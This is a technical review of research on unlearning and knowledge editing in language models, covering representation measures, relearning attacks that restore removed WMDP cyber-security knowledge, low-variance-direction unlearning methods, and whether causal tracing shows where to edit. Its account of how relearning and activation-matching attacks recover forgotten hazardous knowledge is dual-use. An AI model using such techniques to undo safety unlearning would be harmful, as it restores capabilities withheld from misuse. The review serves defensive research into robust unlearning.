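Suppose a layer's activations contain only two numbers, and four inputs produce (5, 3), (3, 5), (−3, −5) and (−5, −3). These points lie close to the diagonal on which both numbers are equal, and that diagonal is the first principal component. The variance along it, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 32. The second component is perpendicular to the diagonal and has a variance of 2, so the first component accounts for 94% of the total variance.

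An update that moves the activation (5, 3) to (4, 2) changes only its position along the diagonal, while one that moves it to (4, 4) changes only its position across the diagonal. Both moves have a length of 1.41, so distance alone can't distinguish them.

### Four measures of internal change

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared original, unlearned and relearned models with four measures:

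- PCA similarity is the cosine similarity between a layer's first principal component before and after the update.
- PCA shift is how far the average activation moves along the original model's first two components. If $\Delta_{l,1}$ and $\Delta_{l,2}$ are these movements in layer $l$ of $L$ layers, the mean PCA distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \sqrt{\Delta_{l,1}^2 + \Delta_{l,2}^2}$$

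- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the mean subtracted. With $K_X = XX^\top$ and $K_Y = YY^\top$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_X^2)\,\text{Tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

- Fisher information estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability. Rescaling the query and key matrices would change it, but not the other three measures.

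CKA is 1 if the two arrangements are identical apart from a rotation or a change of overall size. But it gives very little weight to directions with low variance. In the two-number example, deleting the second component would leave CKA at 0.998. The mean PCA distance ignores all but two directions, and movements in opposite directions cancel when it averages over inputs. An update could therefore remove a lot of detail from the activations and barely change either measure.

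Lee, Kim and Jo tested scores based on CKA and Fisher information in the same way as their Unlearning Depth Score. The CKA score ranked pairs of models correctly only about 65% of the time and the Fisher score 71%, where chance is 50%. These scores measured similarity to a retrained reference model, whereas Xu and colleagues measured change from the original model, but the result is still a reason not to treat either measure as a test of what knowledge a model contains.

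### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

The main experiments tested unlearning of scientific abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B. A single unlearning request caused modest forgetting that relearning mostly reversed. The model also received 100 requests in a row with gradient ascent, then relearned the whole forget set. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

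| Learning rate | PCA distance after unlearning | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

All three models did badly after unlearning, but only the one with a very large PCA distance failed to recover. Xu and colleagues conclude that the distance predicts whether forgetting is reversible, though in this comparison the learning rate would have predicted this equally well. The model that failed to recover could also no longer do anything, so it offers little guidance on removing one body of knowledge.

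The distance is less reliable across methods and datasets, and there is evidently no fixed value beyond which forgetting becomes permanent. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.56, and relearning raised accuracy from 0% to 77.2%. NPO at a higher learning rate produced a smaller distance, 1.26, but relearning raised accuracy less, from 20.6% to 43.6%. When Yi-6B unlearned TOFU at the highest learning rate, relearning reduced the distance only from 12.0 to 11.0, whereas it reduced a similar distance in the table above from 11.5 to 1.4.

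They found one seemingly irreversible case without a total collapse, using gradient difference with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 27.8% and rose only to 31.5% after further training on unrelated data. But retain-set accuracy also fell by 14 points. The further training also used no forget data, whereas in their main experiments training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance.

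### Small changes near the output

Xu and colleagues also explain how accuracy can collapse while activations barely change. A model converts its final hidden activation into a score for each token, so a small change to the last weights can alter many answers. If the right token scores 5.0 and a wrong one 4.9, raising the wrong token's score by 0.2 changes the answer, even though every earlier layer may compute exactly what it did before. They suggest that some forgetting is irreversible because larger changes spread over many layers can compound one another.

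One of their results fits this account. Gradient ascent at the lowest learning rate reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy to 0.1% with a PCA distance of just 1.8, and relearning restored it to 73.2%. But this doesn't show that the damage was in the last layers. Copying the original model's last layers back into the unlearned model would test that directly.

If a model can't recover knowledge without further training, that isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed either. Yi-6B scored 0% after another run of 100 unlearning requests. Its score stayed below 0.1% with 4-bit quantisation, rephrased inputs, a jailbreak prompt or five examples from the forget set, but relearning raised it to 78.2%.

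### Change and recovery along each component

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured change along all the principal components instead of only the first two. They recorded the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on facts from WMDP's cyber-security questions. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be an activation in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let $v_k$ be the $k$-th component of the original activations. Then

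$$\text{change ratio}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o, v_j\rangle|}, \qquad \text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle}$$

The change ratio is the share of the total movement that falls along a component. The recovery ratio is the share of that component's movement that relearning reverses. If unlearning moves an activation from (5, 3) to (1, 1) and relearning then moves it to (3.9, 3.5), the change ratios are 0.75 along the diagonal and 0.25 across it, and the corresponding recovery ratios are 0.9 and 0.2.

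Real models showed a similar pattern. The first few components held most of the variance. Unlearning moved activations mainly along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. Unlearning moved activations less along the low-variance components, and relearning reversed much less of that movement. The pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and other methods, and for both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

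Xiao and colleagues propose a theory that would help explain the concentration of change. It predicts that the average squared change along a component is proportional to the component's variance $\sigma_k^2$. If so, unlearning moves activations equally far in every direction relative to their normal spread in that direction.

### The recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for recovery after $T$ steps of relearning, where $c$ is a positive constant:

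$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T)$$

A simpler case shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose that a single output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and that relearning reduces its squared error. Let $e_k$ be the remaining error in the weights along component $k$. Inputs that vary more along this component produce larger gradients, so the average gradient is $\sigma_k^2 e_k$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $c$ gives

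$$e_k \rightarrow (1 - c\,\sigma_k^2)\,e_k$$

After $T$ small relearning steps, a fraction of about $\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$ of the error remains. The gradient argument behind FRAG also relies on the fact that weights change less when their inputs are weak.

The table applies the formula to the variances in the two-number example, with $c = 0.001$.

| Relearning steps | Recovery, variance 32 | Recovery, variance 2 |
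|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 86% |

The low-variance direction needs 16 times as many steps to recover by the same amount. The formula therefore predicts a delay, not permanent removal.

This does not necessarily contradict the results from Xu and colleagues, because the formula assumes small updates. In their results, very large movements along the first two components were irreversible, but those movements accompanied the collapse of the whole model. The mean PCA distance also leaves out the low-variance directions, which Xiao and colleagues expect to matter most for lasting removal.

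### Unlearning along low-variance directions

An earlier method already avoided the main directions. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that ordinary unlearning damages knowledge that many facts share. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation $a$ entering it and the gradient $g$ at its output:

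$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g a^\top$$

Facts with similar activations and gradients receive similar updates. In a small Llama model, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France affected the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the two updates. An attacker who trains on related text repairs the shared knowledge, which also restores the removed facts.

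CIR removes the mean direction and the main principal components from both $a$ and $g$ before computing the update. In the two-number example, removing the first component from the activation (5, 3) leaves (1, −1). The resulting update has no effect on an input such as (4, 4), which lies on the diagonal. AlphaEdit also restricts updates to less-used directions, but it finds them using the facts that should be preserved. CIR can use the forget set itself, assuming that what those texts have in common is mostly general knowledge.

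That assumption suits individual facts better than general behaviour. Sondej and Yang warn that tendencies such as deceptiveness may rely on patterns common to many texts, which CIR would leave unchanged.

Evidence from 50 unlearning runs links side effects to the recovery of forgotten material. Forgetting survived relearning if it happened before the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%, but relearning could usually reverse later forgetting. The 0.1% threshold was chosen by trial and error as the highest for which this held, so the exact figure needs testing on new runs.

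Xiao and colleagues apply a similar filter to the unlearning loss. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the mean direction and main components from the activations before computing the loss. They combined it with RMU and MLP Breaking, a loss from Sondej and Yang that pushes each MLP block's output to be perpendicular to its original value. They then relearned 80% of the forget set and tested the models on the other 20%, following Deeb and Roger's split-set design.

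The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cyber-security questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these and 65.1% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
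| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last combination preserved general knowledge and recovered by only 5.7 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking, and MCU without CIR barely helped RMU. The two MLP Breaking models with CIR started from different accuracies, which makes their gains hard to compare, so Xiao and colleagues compared versions that had forgotten equally well. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.9% without MCU and from 23.9% to 32.6% with it, so MCU seems to limit recovery.

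A further control supports the focus on the main directions. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR removes the mean and the top 31 components from the loss. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with MCU, compared with 37.6% when 32 random directions were removed instead, which was about the same as removing none. Removing just the mean and the first component gave 32.4%, so most of the benefit on this dataset came from avoiding those two directions.

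There are other ways to resist relearning besides working with low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues also combined MLP Breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss. Accuracy on cyber-security questions after relearning was 28.5%, lower than with MCU, but MCU did better on biology questions and historical dates. The held-out cyber-security set contains only about 40 questions, so differences of a few points may not be meaningful.

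### Testing the theory's assumptions

The recovery formula treats the activations as a linear function of the weights, which is reasonable only for small updates. RMU's effects were not small. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 12 points and raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 21%, compared with only 0.1% for MLP Breaking with CIR. The linear approximation is therefore least reliable for the fragile methods whose failure it is meant to explain. The measured recovery ratios don't depend on this approximation, but they mainly support the ordering of the directions. Measuring recovery at several points during relearning would test whether it follows the exponential curve.

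The theory also assumes that the relearning data has the same main directions as the forget data. This is probably true in the split-set test, because both parts come from the same set of facts. Xu and colleagues provide a rougher check with other kinds of data. They took a Yi-6B model whose forget-set accuracy had fallen to 0% and retrained it on different amounts of text, measured relative to the size of the forget set.

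| Amount of training data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Forget data restored accuracy much faster, as the theory would predict if it matches the damaged directions best. But unrelated text eventually restored most of the accuracy too, so an attacker may not need closely matched data. Some of this recovery was probably repair of general language ability, since the unlearning had damaged the whole model. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how similar the three datasets' main directions were.

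The third assumption is that the attacker can do only a limited amount of training, because according to the formula, enough steps would reverse any change. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that low-variance directions mostly carry details specific to one fact, so training on other facts may never restore them. This is plausible for independent facts, but it gives no protection against an attacker who already has the removed material. Their cyber-security attacks lasted 100 epochs, which is a fairly demanding test for such a small dataset but doesn't rule out recovery with longer training.

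An attacker might also speed up recovery along the low-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues tried training the unlearned model to match the original model's activations. This attack raised accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7% after unlearning by MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, compared with 25.2% to 58.6% after unlearning by gradient ascent. But the attack minimises the squared difference between activations, which high-variance directions can easily dominate. Dividing the difference along each component by its normal spread would give the low-variance directions more influence and make the attack a harder test.

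## Whether tracing where a fact is processed tells us where to edit

Locate-then-edit methods need to find where a model processes a fact. The best-known way is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced with ROME. It identifies the activations that matter for an answer. Many researchers have used it to decide which weights to edit, but later experiments cast doubt on that use.

### Causal tracing step by step

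Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell that the prompt is about the Space Needle, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
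3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the noise again but replaces one hidden activation, at one token and one layer, with its clean value. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in the clean, corrupted and restored runs, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

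Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.90 to 0.02, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.46. The total effect is 0.88 and the indirect effect is 0.44, so restoring that activation recovers half of the probability the noise removed.

In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the hidden activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLP blocks recall facts about the subject, and conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well.

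They then made ROME edits at different layers and tokens. The edits carried over best to rephrased questions when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. This was close to the peak in the tracing results, which supported editing a middle MLP layer.

Causal tracing measures activations, while editing changes weights. A hidden activation contains everything earlier layers have added, so if the weights of layer 10 supplied the answer, restoring the activation at layer 15 would also recover the answer. Restoring only an MLP block's output narrows the search, but that output also depends on what the block receives from earlier layers.

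### Tracing results and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the trace of a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, traced the MLP outputs in windows of five neighbouring layers, and made ROME edits at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main outcome, the rewrite score, is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. If $p$ is that probability before the edit and $p'$ the probability after it,

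$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

Many traces peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J, with some peaking in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. Yet ROME edits at layer 6, its default, had an average rewrite score of 99%. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for facts with a strong trace there. But the correlation between trace strength and edit success at that layer was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to zero at most other layers.

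The table shows what share of the variation in two scores each predictor explains. The paraphrase score is calculated the same way as the other score, but with rephrased prompts.

| Predictor | Rewrite score | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% | 27.9% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% |

The 94.7% figure makes the choice of layer look more important than it was. Average rewrite scores exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the explained variation probably comes from failed edits to the last layer. Scores this close to the maximum also vary too little for tracing to predict much. The paraphrase scores are more informative because they varied much more among facts edited at the same layer, but tracing still explained only another 2.4% of their variation.

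Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, because most facts may be spread over many layers, so that any edit would hit part of the fact. Tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, another set of questions, and a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

These results are consistent with the earlier match between tracing and editing, which compared averages over many facts. Middle layers can score well on average in both tracing and editing even if the trace for a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. The results also fit the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact, since an editor could then write the new answer into a layer that never held the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that such an edit overrides what the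 other layers contribute, which would explain why an edit can succeed while leaving the original fact recoverable.

A trace can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three prompts it used. This is only one example, but a trace that shifts by up to eight layers with the wording is a poor basis for choosing a single layer to edit.

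### Erasing, amplifying and forcing a fact

Tracing looks for where a model processes true answers, so inserting a false answer may be the wrong task for testing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, using ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer alone explains some of the variation in the rewrite score, and the last column gives the largest additional share that tracing explained with any of these methods.

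| Task | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer more likely when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

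Fact forcing is the exception because it uses the same noisy input and the same target as causal tracing. For fine-tuning of one layer, tracing alone explained 10.4% of the variation in this task, while the choice of layer explained 69.7%. The link is statistically clear but has little practical use. Few developers would want to edit a model's response to a scrambled name, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

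Fact erasure is the closest of these tasks to unlearning. Tracing did not help choose where to erase a fact, but Hase and colleagues measured only how far the true answer's probability fell immediately after the edit. Editing a layer could be no better than editing others for suppressing an answer and still be better for removing it permanently.

More recent results vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing strength and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the traces had weakened. Two other localisation methods agreed with causal tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream.

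Some editing methods still rely on tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) picks the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total indirect effect. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats tracing results as "storage patterns". It edits early layers to change a rule's formulas and descriptions, and middle layers to change its instances. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead uses the gradients of the old and new answers to choose layers.

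Tracing may still work better than a crude default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of the multimodal model Gemma3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time in the traced layers and 94.8% in the last three. The traced layers scored better on a more detailed test of whether the edits generalised (75.0 against 70.9), but worse on the corresponding test of side effects (17.4 against 19.8).

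### Successful edits at random locations

Researchers also reason in the opposite direction and take a successful edit as confirmation that they found the right place. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up its attention blocks). An earlier method trains a classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a fixed vector to their outputs.

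In initial tests, adding vectors to the selected heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative, while adding vectors to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch repeated the random choice 16 times and found a highly significant difference. But this may not mean the selected heads are special. The method derives both the choice of heads and the vectors from the same activations, so it might be bad at finding vectors for other heads.

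They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Let $r$ be the hidden activation after an attention block, $o$ the combined output of all the block's heads, and $W_h$ the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the hidden activation. For a chosen set of heads $S$, the edited activation is

$$r' = r + (a^\top o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Training sets the vectors $b_h$, which determine what the edit adds, and the vector $a$, which determines how strongly the edit acts on each input. The objective favours true answers over false ones.

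With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. But random sets of 16 heads often did just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had a high classifier accuracy.

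The single-head edits changed only the chosen head's output, but $a^\top o$ could draw on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A stricter test would restrict $a^\top o$ to that head too. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have had some connection with truthfulness.

Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and a single fact stored in MLP weights may behave differently. Still, a successful edit supports a claim about location only if edits elsewhere fail despite equal effort. ROME's success at a middle layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the original fact, especially since ROME also works at most other layers.

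### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but argue that other kinds of localisation can help. They build on earlier work dividing factual recall into stages. In the lookup stage, early MLP layers add facts about a subject to its hidden activation. In the extraction stage, later components move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Editing the extraction stage could stop one form of answer while leaving the fact available to other components.

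They argue that methods which score components by their effect on the final answer tend to select the extraction stage. One such method is causal tracing. Another is attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of restoring an activation from its gradient:

$$\text{effect of } h \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})^\top\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

Here $m$ is a score for the right answer. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so the experimenter doesn't need a separate run for each restoration.

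Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers by hand in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. They trained classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLP blocks where accuracy rose quickly (layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two). The answers in CounterFact don't fall into a few categories, so for those facts the researchers first found the components that directly affect the answer, then selected the MLP blocks that influence the answer through those components.

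One experiment made the models unlearn the sport of every basketball player by fine-tuning only the chosen components. The table gives the share of these players whose sport the models still identified correctly, with the usual prompt and with a multiple-choice prompt listing four sports.

| Weights trained | Usual prompt | Multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
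| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All components | 0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training only the components that attribution patching selected produced a model that seemed to have forgotten the players until the question format changed. Training the lookup layers worked best, but training every component came fairly close. The table is therefore stronger evidence against restricting updates to the components these tracing methods select than for localisation in general.

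### Relearning after edits to lookup layers

Guo and colleagues edited models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 random athletes, then tested whether the original facts were recoverable. Following Deeb and Roger's split-set design, they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

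If these figures are plain accuracies, guessing among three sports would score about 33%. A result of 20% would then mean the model mostly kept the false answers the edit had taught it, which doesn't prove it had lost the true ones. More importantly, Guo and colleagues' appendix describes training all components, all MLPs or random components as "competitive" with training the lookup layers on this test. Choosing components by causal tracing clearly made the edits easier to reverse, but the advantage of choosing lookup layers over not localising at all is much less certain.

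The test distinguished the methods on only this one task. When the forget set contained every player of one sport, all the edited models fully recovered, since the answers for half of the players revealed the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the attack was probably too weak to show differences between the methods.

Guo and colleagues also looked for the old answers in the activations by training classifiers on athletes whose facts they had left alone, then applying them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by tracing, the classifiers could still identify the true sport from early layers almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, the classifiers detected the true sport least often and the new one earliest in the network. Part of this difference follows from the design, because changing a late layer can't alter activations in earlier ones.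 In Gemma-2-9B, edits to other MLPs and to the whole model did about as well as lookup edits.

The size of the updates doesn't seem to explain the advantage over tracing, because the tracing, lookup and random selections all contained the same number of trainable weights. A further control replaced fine-tuning with learned masks that set individual weights to zero, and compared masks of equal size. Masks in the lookup layers still did best on multiple-choice questions.

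The evidence that tracing favours extraction MLPs is better for attribution patching than for causal tracing. In one CounterFact experiment, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. It didn't favour extraction MLPs in that experiment, so its poor results may need a different explanation. Another limitation is that the lookup layers were chosen manually, which took judgement and a separate analysis for each dataset. The choice also left out attention heads, although some of them affected how the models represented an athlete's sport.

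### Storage, processing and editability

If a classifier can predict an athlete's sport from a layer's activations, the information is available there, but the model may not use it. If restoring an activation brings back the answer, the model can use that activation, but earlier weights may have supplied its content. A successful edit shows only that changing those weights can change the answer. None of these results identifies the weights that originally stored the fact, which is why some researchers inject knowledge into weights they have chosen in advance.

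In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for a smallest set of layers that a subject's activation must pass through for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they sent Merkel's activation through only some of the early layers. At the layers it skipped, they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for that answer. They repeated the search on 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models.

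| Average result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed, including the input embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

No single layer retrieved a typical fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because an edit can succeed by disrupting any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. They also conclude that facts are stored across several layers, but their evidence doesn't establish this because, as they acknowledge, a necessary layer may only transform the activation into a form that later layers can use.

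The alternative routes matter for unlearning because an update that blocks the main route might leave another one intact. But Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear whether a model ever uses these routes without an experimenter's intervention. They also swapped activations without changing any weights. Running the same search on an edited model would show whether it can still produce the old answer by another route.

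## Tests in models whose storage site is known

To judge a localisation method, we need to know which weights store the target. In an ordinary model nobody knows this, and using a different localisation method to find out is circular. As Boglioni and colleagues point out, comparing two methods only measures whether they agree. Suppose one method ranks neurons by their gradients and another by their activations, and both select the same 100 neurons for the fact that a certain clock tower is in York. Those neurons may store the fact, or they may respond to any question about English cities.

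The way out is to choose the weights first and then train the knowledge into them. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this with 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence they took a fresh copy of a model, picked 1% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those vectors until the copy had memorised the sentence. Each localisation method then named the neurons it considered responsible. If $\Gamma$ is the set of neurons that the researchers had trained and $\hat\Gamma$ the set that the method named,

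$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\Gamma \cap \hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}$$

The table gives the average recall for Pythia-6.9B when a method could name 1% or 5% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | Naming 1% | Naming 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Slimming | 39.9% | 66.5% |
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 76.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 27.2% |
| Activations | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The two best methods come from network pruning and find which neurons a model can do without while still reproducing the text. Even these missed about 60% of the trained neurons when limited to selecting as many neurons as had been trained. The activation method scores each neuron by multiplying its coefficient by the length of its value vector. It is poorly suited to this test because the injection changes the value vectors and has little direct effect on the coefficients.

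The most direct method also did badly. It switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model reproduces the sentence. On Pythia-2.8B, it found 10.6% of the trained neurons, compared with 37.0% for Slimming, probably because thousands of neurons stored the sentence together, so switching off any one made little difference.

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining. Nobody knows where a model stores such text, so they switched off the neurons that each method identified and checked what the model forgot. Switching off the 0.5% of its neurons identified by Hard Concrete made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens on average. But with every method, switching off the neurons also damaged the model's memory of other passages, so the neurons weren't specific to one text. The five methods ranked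 in the same order on both tests, which is some evidence that results from injected text also apply to natural text.

### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong place

Even a perfect localisation method would be of little use if unlearning worked equally well elsewhere. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues tested this on TOFU with two models of 7 and 8 billion weights:

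1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retain set, which gave them a retrained reference model.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned about the 20 forgotten authors was therefore due to changes in this region.
3. They picked another 10% from the remaining vectors. They then ran each unlearning method twice, once changing only the true region and once changing only the random one.

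They compared the two runs with two scores that account for the trade-off between forgetting and utility. To get a range of unlearning strengths, they mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%. For each mixture they computed forget strength, which is 1 minus the extraction strength on the forget set, and retain strength, which is the extraction strength on the retain set. One of the scores, AUES, is the area under the curve of retain strength against forget strength.

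Suppose that three mixtures have forget strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1 and retain strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The area is then

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 + 0.8}{2} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.8 + 0.2}{2} = 0.70$$

A method that destroyed both kinds of knowledge at the same rate would score 0.5, if the original model knew both sets perfectly.

The other score, MU95, is TOFU's forget quality at the point where utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test of whether the model's answers differ from those of the retrained reference. The best possible score is zero. In an earlier comparison, the original models scored −20.4 (Llama) and −21.1 (OLMo).

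The table shows averages over five runs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Weighted gradient ascent gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

| Method | AUES, random region | AUES, true region | MU95, random region | MU95, true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
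| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the same was true for OLMo2-7B-Instruct (all p > 0.3). Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

These scores also suggest that none of the methods worked very well. Several AUES values are close to 0.5, so the models lost answers they were meant to keep almost as fast as those they were meant to forget. Even at the best MU95 score, −8.56, a statistical test could easily distinguish the unlearned model from the reference. The researchers deliberately used no retain data during unlearning, which may explain the poor selectivity. If a method damages most of what the model learned about invented authors, where the damage starts may matter little.

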